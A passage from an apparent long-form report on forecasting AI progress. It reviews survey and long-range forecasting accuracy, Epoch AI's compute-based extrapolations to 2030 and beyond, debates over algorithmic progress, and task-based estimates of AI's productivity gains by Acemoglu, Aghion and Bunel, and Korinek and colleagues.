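| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
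| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench. Some who underestimated the score had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. Two of the outcomes are less reliable than they look, because the RE-Bench result covers five of its seven tasks and the maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks during the year.

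The forecasts of revenue were too low partly because of an error in the survey's background information. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have led to about $22 billion from the correct starting point, still well below the actual figure.

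Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. About 87 percent of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained it, so participants were slightly too cautious about those benchmarks. They were overconfident about revenue, for which they had fewer past figures to extend, and only 58 percent of those ranges contained the answer.

Other questions concerned the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median participant saw a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it did. A question about the persuasion rating was never resolved, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. Forecasters who rely on a company's internal scale to resolve questions risk the company changing it, and the risk is greater for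 longer-range forecasts.

These participants predicted benchmark results better than the tournament's participants had, but they were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three, and most of them already believed in rapid progress. It is therefore unclear whether they did well because of skill or because their starting view happened to be favourable. Three named staff members of the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but their worst results came from overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

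The project remarks that a group whose median date for human-level AI was 2030 was about right on benchmarks, which, taken naively, would suggest that human-level AI will arrive around then. That inference also requires an assumption about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for human-level AI differ by decades, largely because they disagree about how much a high benchmark score means for real work.

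The 2026 edition closed to new forecasts on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. The forecasts can't be scored until the year is over.

### Forecasts at ten years and more

An outlook for 2040 must look 14 years ahead, much further than either exercise did. Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed how well people had forecast over such long periods in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found that he could learn very little from them.

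Many old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988 without defining reliability. Others were precise, but the data to check them no longer existed in the right form. A 1967 forecast concerned the number of Americans aged 14 and older, and one of the sources for checking it counted from age 15. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. The forecasts usually couldn't be compared with a simple rule. Even the sponsors of prominent studies seem never to have checked the forecasts' accuracy.

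Muehlhauser's review therefore leaves open whether long-range forecasting works. It also notes that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournaments that made superforecasters known, ran for one to six months, so the title of superforecaster mostly reflects short-range accuracy. AI systems have lately come close to the accuracy of the best human forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, but they are too new to have a ten-year record.

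Better evidence came from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. They gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of these periods ended in 2022. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored two sets of questions, one about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and one about which borders would change. The table shows average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show what a person would have scored by giving every case the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

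| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts became less accurate over longer periods but still beat the base rate at 25 years. On nuclear weapons, the experts clearly did better than the other participants. The experts gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9 percent to those that did not. The other participants gave averages of 52 and 13 percent. Calibration was almost the same in both groups, and the experts' advantage came mainly from distinguishing likely countries from unlikely ones.

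On borders, expertise made no difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that nuclear specialists had firmer knowledge, since the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession. AI forecasters face both kinds of problem. Specialists know the engineering limits on the supply of chips and electricity, while regulation and public reaction look more like the border questions.

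The nuclear result is based on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock chose variables that rarely change to give forecasters a fair chance, and he and his colleagues describe the study as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". For 2040, the study supports using probabilities for quantities that change slowly, such as the size of the workforce, preferably averaged over many forecasters, since averaging helped most at 25 years. It offers much less support for probabilities about AI capability or economic growth under advanced AI, because these have no stable base rate and the tournament's participants misjudged benchmark scores less than three years ahead.

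The study also suggests a check on forecasts with more than one date. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening each year, its chance of happening within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. An annual chance of 5 percent becomes 19 percent over the four years to 2030 and 51 percent over the 14 years to 2040. Most people in the study whose five-year forecast was 10 percent or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The annual chance of an AI breakthrough may well vary, but a forecaster who gives 19 percent for 2030 and 25 percent for 2040 should be able to explain why the annual chance falls after 2030.

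A good record can also come from dismissing a rare event that happens not to occur. In 1997 the nuclear experts put a 5 percent chance on nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the other participants put it at 13 percent. None were used, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if they had been used, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. The same problem affects the tournament's question about 15 percent growth. Each year without such growth will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 2.75 percent over the experts' 19 percent, even if the experts were right about the probability.

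## Epoch AI's extrapolation of current trends to 2030

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a mechanical rule that continued the current trend. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps data on the chips, money and electricity used for AI, based its outlook *AI in 2030* on that rule. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, which appeared in September 2025, and enough has happened since to check parts of it.

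### Why Epoch starts with inputs

Developers have repeatedly found that more training compute produces better models. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and it kept that pace when the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced older designs. Someone who extrapolated this trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of 2024's largest training run reasonably accurately. Companies also order chips and build data centres years ahead, and Epoch judged that their existing plans would sustain the pace until 2028.

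Epoch considered starting from algorithms or data instead of compute. It argued that the most important algorithmic ideas are those that let developers use more compute, and that researchers may need growing amounts of compute to find them. It expected developers to find enough data, partly by having models generate it. Epoch called the role of algorithms a key uncertainty, because AI could improve faster than Epoch forecast if compute was not the limit.

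Epoch did not get a date for AGI from this method. Benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and on some tasks AI systems had made no measurable progress, so there was no trend to extrapolate. One of Epoch's examples of such a task was proving a substantial new theorem without help.

### The figures for 2030

| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Epoch's figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
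| Compute for the largest training run | 4–5× | 10²⁹ operations |
| Cost of the chips and servers for it | 1.9× | about $200 billion |
| Revenue of the largest AI developers | 2–3× | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1× | about 10 gigawatts |
| Capacity of all installed AI chips | 2.3× | equal to 600 million Nvidia H100 chips |

The compute figure is simple to reproduce. Epoch expects the largest models of 2030 to use a thousand times the compute of those of 2025, which implies a starting value of about 10²⁶ operations. With fourfold growth for five years, the result is

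10²⁶ × 4⁵ = 10²⁶ × 1,024 ≈ 10²⁹.

The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years for a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run in 2030 would use 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If it grows only threefold a year, the largest run would use 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would come more than a year late.

The upper end of Epoch's range for growth in training compute, fivefold a year, conflicts with its figure of 2.3-fold annual growth in installed AI chip capacity. A leading training run uses about 2.5 percent of that capacity while it lasts. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the share reaches 40 percent by 2030. If training compute grows fivefold, the share passes 100 percent, which is impossible unless training runs last longer, and Epoch expects their length to level off.

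Small differences in growth rates matter even more for electricity. Epoch puts AI's share of world demand in 2030 at 1.2 percent in some passages and 2.4 percent in a worked example. The example starts from 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and doubles the figure every year to reach 640, but that is the value for 2029. Seven doublings, the number needed to reach 2030, give 1,280 terawatt-hours, or nearly 5 percent of the world demand that Epoch projects. With growth of 1.6-fold a year, which Epoch also uses, the same starting point leads to about 1 percent. Anyone planning power stations would need to know which growth rate is right, but the past few years of data are not enough to tell.

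### Epoch's answers to possible bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the longer work, answers six reasons why the trend might break.

Developers could run out of public text to train on as early as 2027, because people have published between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. Epoch argues that images, video and sound could increase the supply of data tenfold or more, and that models can produce training data themselves. To train its R1 model in reasoning, the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of human-written tokens into trillions of generated ones. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, and Epoch leaves open how far the benefits extend beyond such fields.

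Electricity could run short, since few power plants produce 10 gigawatts. Epoch points out that developers have begun to spread training over several sites, and that solar panels with batteries or gas generators off the grid can supply power quickly. It considers a shortage unlikely before 2028, but concedes that training runs of more than a few gigawatts might be impossible by 2030.

Epoch considered the largest uncertainty to be whether investors would lose patience, but it argues that revenue is growing fast enough to pay for the chips. If the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI doubled every year from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, it would reach about $240 billion by the end of 2028. But companies have to pay for construction before that revenue arrives. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would exceed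 the cash from their operations by the end of the year. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings, so the trend depends more on lenders' confidence than it did when Epoch first described it.

Models could stop improving with more compute, but Epoch found little sign of this in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to have used more training compute than GPT-4, improved on science questions about as much as earlier scaling would have predicted.

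Companies could also turn to more efficient algorithms instead of more compute, or use their chips for inference (running finished models for customers) instead of training. Epoch replies that algorithms have become more efficient for years while compute kept growing. It also argues that companies get the most from their compute by splitting it fairly evenly between training and inference. Suppose that ten times as much training compute lets a model do the same work with a tenth of the inference compute. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then get the same result with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101.

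### From scale to abilities

To forecast what AI will be able to do, Epoch chose benchmarks that resemble useful work and took the best score at each date. It rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1, then fitted an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rescaled score, grow by the same factor every year. For example, if a hypothetical score rises from 20 to 50 percent in one year, the odds rise fourfold, from 0.25 to 1. A year later the odds are 4, or 80 percent, and the year after that they are 16, or 94 percent.

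The curve does not include compute, only time, so Epoch's two sets of forecasts are less connected than its argument suggests. If compute grew at half the expected rate, the formula would still give the same benchmark forecasts. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, differences in training compute account for a little under half of the variation in scores between models.

In software, Epoch expected AI to solve SWE-bench Verified in 2026 and RE-Bench, whose tasks take a person about eight hours, in 2027. It also expected that by 2030 AI would fix bugs, add features and write difficult scientific programs from a clear description. Epoch was less sure about open-ended projects, where an engineer may still have to read the code.

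In mathematics, Epoch thought AI could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027. It expected AI assistants to flesh out a mathematician's proof sketch and translate the proof into a form a computer can check. Epoch said it was "unclear" when AI would prove substantial results on its own, but thought this could plausibly happen before 2030.

In molecular biology, the trends suggested that AI would reliably predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein within a few years, and would answer questions about laboratory procedures well by 2030. Predicting whether any two proteins will interact looked much harder. Epoch expected AI to affect the early stages of drug research but to have almost no effect on the medicines available in 2030, because a new drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval.

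AI weather models were already outperforming conventional ones by 10 to 30 percent on important variables. They also need less computing power. Google DeepMind's GenCast produces a forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, while the leading conventional methods take hours on a supercomputer. Epoch expected the next gains to come in predicting rare events such as hurricanes, provided that someone pays for more sensors and shares the data.

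### Research productivity and GDP

Epoch predicted that AI assistants would make researchers at least 10 to 20 percent more productive in tasks that don't involve experiments. It took this figure from randomised trials in which programmers used Copilot, an early coding assistant. Six of the seven studies it cites found gains of 20 to 70 percent. The seventh, which Epoch considered perhaps the most thorough, found that AI slowed experienced programmers by about 20 percent. It is reasonable to expect later tools to do better, as Epoch did, but applying the figure to mathematicians and biologists is a guess.

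To estimate GDP, Epoch used a model in which workers divide their time among tasks and output depends on all of the tasks together. People can do about 34 percent of American work tasks remotely, and Epoch treated these as the ones AI could speed up.

| Assumption about AI | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|
| Output rises 10% in half of remote tasks | about 1% |
| Output doubles in a tenth of remote tasks | 1–2% |
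| Output doubles in half of remote tasks | 6–10% |

A tenth of remote tasks is 3.4 percent of all tasks. In the model, doubling their output adds less than 3.4 percent to GDP because the other tasks limit total production. For example, a software company that writes twice as much code with the same sales staff will not sell twice as much.

Epoch also checked whether there would be enough chips for AI to do all the tasks that could be done remotely. About three billion people work roughly a third of the time, and a quarter of their tasks could be remote. Using the equivalent of one H100 chip for each person doing those tasks at any given time would take 3 billion × ⅓ × ¼, or 250 million chips, less than half of the projected stock.

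Epoch acknowledged that its economic model estimates the size of the gain but not when it would arrive. It noted that online sales took about a decade to match companies' 1999 investment in information technology. It thought a gain of 1 to 2 percent could arrive by 2030, mainly because that would fit the trend in AI revenue.

### Results by late 2026

Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached nearly 100 percent roughly when Epoch expected, but other abilities arrived early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark of reproducing research results on which AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum 15 months later. Epoch's largest miss was in mathematics, where it forecast helpful assistants for 2030. Fourteen months after that forecast, in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and a mathematician who guided its approach proved the Riemann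 hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers.

That miss follows from the method, which needs several scores above zero to fit a curve. Extrapolation therefore works only for abilities that AI has begun to acquire. It also stops working once scores reach the maximum. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests testing AI on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch now maintains a collection of such problems in mathematics, but nobody knows how hard they are, so there is no natural scale on which to fit a curve.

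Spending on compute has kept pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch also put the growth of total computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year, a little above the 2.3-fold in its 2025 forecast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists a higher Epoch figure, a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, and neither estimate shows a slowdown.

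Epoch named two developments that could make AI progress deviate from its current trend, and both have begun. One is the automation of AI research. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from none in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Led" means it completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

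The other is a deliberate slowdown. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. A delay of that length hardly affects a forecast for 2030, though a legal limit on training would affect it far more. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, delaying the whole trend by six weeks lowers the compute projected for any given date by about 16 percent.

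### Whether compute is still a good guide

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, challenged the idea that compute drives progress, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That is less than Epoch's implied starting value for 2025, and on Epoch's trend the largest run of late 2026 would use four or five times as much.

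Epoch's line follows the largest run by any developer, so Kaplan's statement does not refute it. Anthropic and its rivals may have trained a few much larger models. But a model well below the line can evidently be among the best in the world.

The spending figures support the same conclusion. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, both rough assumptions, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in less than two days, so most of the money must go to other things, such as experiments and serving customers.

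Kaplan's data also separate the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, developers then reward it for solving problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives some of Kaplan's figures. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks.

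| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but o1 and o3 are more capable because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. The table shows that how developers use compute can matter more than a large pretraining run, but not that compute is unimportant, since reinforcement learning uses it too.

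Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. One common measure is how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts this gain at about sixfold a year. If training compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, the combined effect is 27-fold, and algorithms account for ln 6 ÷ ln 27, or 54 percent of it. If compute only doubles, their share is 72 percent. *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum post, suggests 60 or 80 percent. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate of the yearly gain, measuring how quickly later developers match a level already reached. A commenter replied that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

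Progress in capabilities has also sped up without a matching change in compute. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of four measures. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

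The roughly doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic may be a second acceleration. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and suspected the use of AI in research. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and it may hold only for well-specified tasks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had earlier raised the possibility that Anthropic made one unusually large jump in compute for its Mythos model, which cost about five times as much to use.

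Compute is still worth watching. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on larger runs. Kaplan, too, considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The compute trend remains a good basis for estimating electricity, chips and investment, but a poor one for predicting when particular abilities will arrive. In mathematics, it led Epoch to forecast a date that was several years too late.

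### Capability and use

One objection to Epoch's outlook is that it equates capability with use. The GDP model begins with tasks in which output has already doubled, but a high benchmark score doesn't by itself double output. Firms first have to trust the system, reorganise the work around it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

Epoch warned that deployment and social impact "may significantly lag capabilities", and it rated each field on reliability, fit with existing work, cost and data. Software did best on all four, since programmers can test code quickly and most errors do little harm. Predicting molecules did badly on reliability and data, because checking a prediction takes laboratory work. But Epoch gave these ratings only as ticks and crosses in a table, and did not convert them into a delay in years or a smaller gain in GDP.

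Epoch AI's later findings show why an outlook based on its method needs a separate forecast of adoption, with its own data. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, although two of them lead its capability index. In biology, where Epoch had expected AI assistants to become routine, 17 percent of preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge the use of language models, though some researchers probably use them without saying so.

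### Beyond 2030

Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, extended the trends beyond 2030 in a 2025 Epoch AI podcast. In the scenario they considered most likely, compute grows quickly until about 2030 and more slowly afterwards, because each new round of data centres takes longer to build. By about 2035, AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and the economy grows by 10 percent a year. Robots then take over physical work, with hundreds of millions in use around 2038. One of the two offered no forecast for 2040, saying "we are at the point where my forecasting fails".

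Each step of the reasoning is less well supported than the last. One speaker expected training compute to grow only 2.5- to threefold a year once training runs stopped getting longer, yet both speakers accepted 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which needs fourfold annual growth. The other speaker dated full cognitive automation to 2034 by assuming, without any measurement to support the number, that the remaining tasks would need about 100 times more compute than the largest run of 2030.

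The growth figure depends on a rule of thumb that automating 1 percent of tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. Raising growth from 2 to 10 percent would then require automating another 8 percent of tasks every year. The speakers estimated that purely remote tasks take up 30 percent of American working time, so these would run out in less than four years. Sustaining 10 percent growth after that would require machines that do physical work, or some other source of growth.

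Sevilla and Edelman therefore ended with three questions they could not answer by extrapolating trends: how fast factories can build robots, how much faster science moves when far more researchers work on it, and how much an intelligence well above the human level adds. They imagined spending $10 trillion on robots at $100,000 each, which would buy 100 million, roughly the number of motor vehicles the world makes in a year. Denain and Rivière (2026) have since studied the first question in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, using comparable industries, factory construction times, and the supply of parts. Because so few capable robots are in use, such comparisons are a better starting point than a trend.

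Readers can easily mistake the podcast's most likely story for a middle estimate. One speaker's median date for these events was perhaps a decade later than the date in the story, because he saw more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. Edelman and Sevilla said themselves that their exact sequence of events is very unlikely. An outlook that quotes their "10 percent growth by 2035" should say that they considered this the most likely path and that at least one of them expected it to take longer.

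Epoch has since examined the effect of adding researchers. Some theorists expect automated research to set off an explosion in AI capability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than human ones, and that better software could then raise capabilities dramatically without any new chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that this assumes research can always make use of more researchers, even though two teams that make the same discovery contribute little more than one.

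Trammell's model adds a ceiling:

effective research = min(research inputs, the amount that can usefully run in parallel).

The ceiling exists partly because some steps in an experiment can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't shorten each one. Researchers also have to divide the work, avoid duplication and combine their results, which gets harder as there are more of them. Better tools raise the ceiling, and what happens after automation depends on how fast they raise it.

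If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research inputs, the usual prediction of an explosion holds, provided its other assumptions do too. If it rises more slowly than inputs but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Trammell thinks automated researchers will probably be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and notes instantly, so the ceiling may jump when they arrive. They may also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding more of them.

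Past growth rates aren't enough to determine which of these cases applies, because there have rarely been enough human researchers to reach the ceiling. Trammell writes that the rate at which the ceiling rises "has barely been studied" and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and record the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. They would then improve the tools for coordination and measure how far that point moves. Forecasters for 2040 could then use a measured value instead of having to assume one.

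## One productivity formula and three very different answers

Epoch AI's outlook went from benchmark scores to GDP without forecasting how many firms would use AI. Economists often make that step with a short formula with a separate term for AI use. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied it to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first released in April 2024, and calculated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 percent in ten years. Two months later, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used different numbers in the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got almost 7 percent. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, got between 0.7 and 14 percent over six years, depending on the scenario.

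### How the formula works

The approach treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as drafting a contract, answering a complaint or laying bricks. Economists call a task "exposed" if AI could do it or speed it up considerably. Using AI pays off for only some of the exposed tasks. Where firms do use it, they save part of the labour cost, and labour is itself only part of the total cost, because the work also needs offices, computers and other capital. Multiplying these four quantities gives the gain in TFP:

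TFP gain = GDP share of exposed tasks × share of them profitable to automate × average labour cost saving × labour share.

Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978, justifies multiplying by cost shares. Suppose electricity makes up 2 percent of all costs in an economy, and a better generator makes it 10 percent cheaper to produce. The economy can then make everything it made before for 0.2 percent less, which is 10 percent of 2 percent. Firms will also use more electricity now that it costs less, but after a small change this adds almost nothing to the saving, because they had already balanced electricity against their other inputs.

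The theorem holds for small changes in an economy where prices reflect costs. It can fail if firms with little competition charge far more than their costs, because spending on an input then no longer reflects what it contributes. It also becomes inaccurate when costs fall a lot, because the cost shares change. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are complements, so a firm cannot easily make up for too little of one task by doing more of another. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, those tasks take a smaller share of spending, and further savings on them raise productivity by less. In their most extreme scenario, AI performs work that starts at 18 percent of all costs and makes it 55 percent cheaper. Their equations imply that its share of spending falls to about 13 percent. The simple formula gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent, and the full model gives 13.4 percent. The two results are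 almost the same for smaller gains.

### How a tenfold gap arises

Acemoglu's calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years.

Aghion and Bunel's is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent over ten years.

The MIT Stone Center's online tool *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares these inputs with those of Korinek and colleagues and lets readers enter their own values.

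| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share profitable, or in use | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.72% | 3.24% | 14.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
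| Percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.25 |

Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most three times Acemoglu's, but multiplied together they produce an estimate about 10 times as large (3.0 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.07). On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for 47 percent of the gap, profitability for 33 percent and cost savings for 17 percent, so most of the gap would remain even if everyone agreed on how much time AI saves.

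The last three columns use somewhat different definitions. Korinek and colleagues count the share of work that firms will actually do with AI by 2030, which can be lower than the share for which AI would be profitable. They also state the saving as a logarithm. Their 0.45 corresponds to a productivity gain of 57 percent, or a cost reduction of 36 percent, so it can't be compared directly with Acemoglu's 27 percent. Their modest scenario still resembles Acemoglu's estimate in every input. The main difference is that the gain arrives in six years instead of ten.

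### The evidence behind each input

Acemoglu's figure for exposure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much of each task in the US government's catalogue of occupations 2023 language models could do. They sorted the tasks into five categories, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle category contains tasks for which AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work. According to Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Acemoglu counted only tasks that AI could more than half complete, and he left out the middle category because he read its score of 0.5 as 50 percent of the work. Arnon, of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, counts these tasks at 70 percent. He also gives more weight to the next category, which brings his estimate of exposure to 40 percent of GDP instead of 20. That change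 alone would double Acemoglu's result to 1.3 percent, without any new assumption about what AI can do.

Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent from a 2023 study that rates human abilities instead of tasks. The study gives a share of tasks, not of GDP, and they assumed the two shares are similar.

Newer measures of exposure do not fit neatly into the formula. Korinek and colleagues start from observed use of Anthropic's Claude in late 2025. They calculate the share of working time spent on tasks with significant Claude use, counting that time at half where Claude only assists. The average is 14 percent across all occupations and 22 percent in office, professional and sales work. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, measure potential instead. They simulate a worker doing each task with a chatbot's help and estimate the time saved at each step.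 By this measure, AI could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47 percent of American occupations, but people hardly use Claude for 79 percent of the tasks with large potential savings. Apart from chatbots' own limits, such as their inability to do physical work, the main obstacles were privacy rules and companies' internal computer systems. The simulation excludes agents that operate software on their own, so it may already understate what AI can do.

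There is less evidence on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that, at the costs at the time, American firms would gain from automating only 23 percent of the vision tasks that AI could do. Aghion and Bunel object that language models are a different technology and that costs will not stay the same for a decade. Svanberg and colleagues projected that the share would rise to about 50 percent after ten years if costs fell by roughly 20 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halved every year. Aghion and Bunel chose 50 percent because computing costs were falling by 22 percent a year, according to one estimate.

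Korinek and colleagues base this input on adoption surveys. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI. Firms that use AI rarely use it for everything, so the researchers assume that people did 10 percent of the exposed work with AI in mid-2026. The 10 percent figure is a judgement, but statisticians can update the surveys behind it every year.

Acemoglu's figure for cost savings, 27 percent, is the average of results from two experiments published in 2023. In one, customer service workers with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive. In the other, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, increased the speed of professional writing by 40 percent. Acemoglu left out a third study, in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 56 percent faster, because the task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel's average was 40 percent because they included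 the Copilot study and used 25 percent for customer service, the gain workers reached after a few months.

These models are several generations old. A 2025 study found that programmers completed 26 percent more tasks with Copilot, and Korinek and colleagues assume productivity gains of 35 to 57 percent for mid-2026, based on field trials and leading firms. An estimate from Claude conversations is far higher, roughly a fivefold gain. Korinek and colleagues set their starting values at about a quarter of that estimate on the logarithmic scale. This caution seems right, because people probably bring AI the tasks it does best, which would inflate the estimate.

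Putting the mid-2026 values into the formula gives 0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25 percent, or 0.38 percent with the highest assumed savings. If these inputs are about right, AI has already produced between two-fifths and just over half of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. National statistics could not confirm a gain this small, because productivity ordinarily fluctuates by more.

### Acemoglu's case for low inputs

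Acemoglu's numbers are also low for a reason unrelated to the age of the experiments. The early studies tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Many other tasks depend on context and have no objective outcome for an AI system to learn from. Acemoglu expected smaller savings on these and lowered the ten-year estimate to less than 0.55 percent, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). In Fortune (2024), he said that physicians, for example, could benefit from AI in diagnosis but would need much more reliable models. He estimated that AI would meaningfully affect only 4.6 percent of American tasks within a decade (20 percent times 23 percent).

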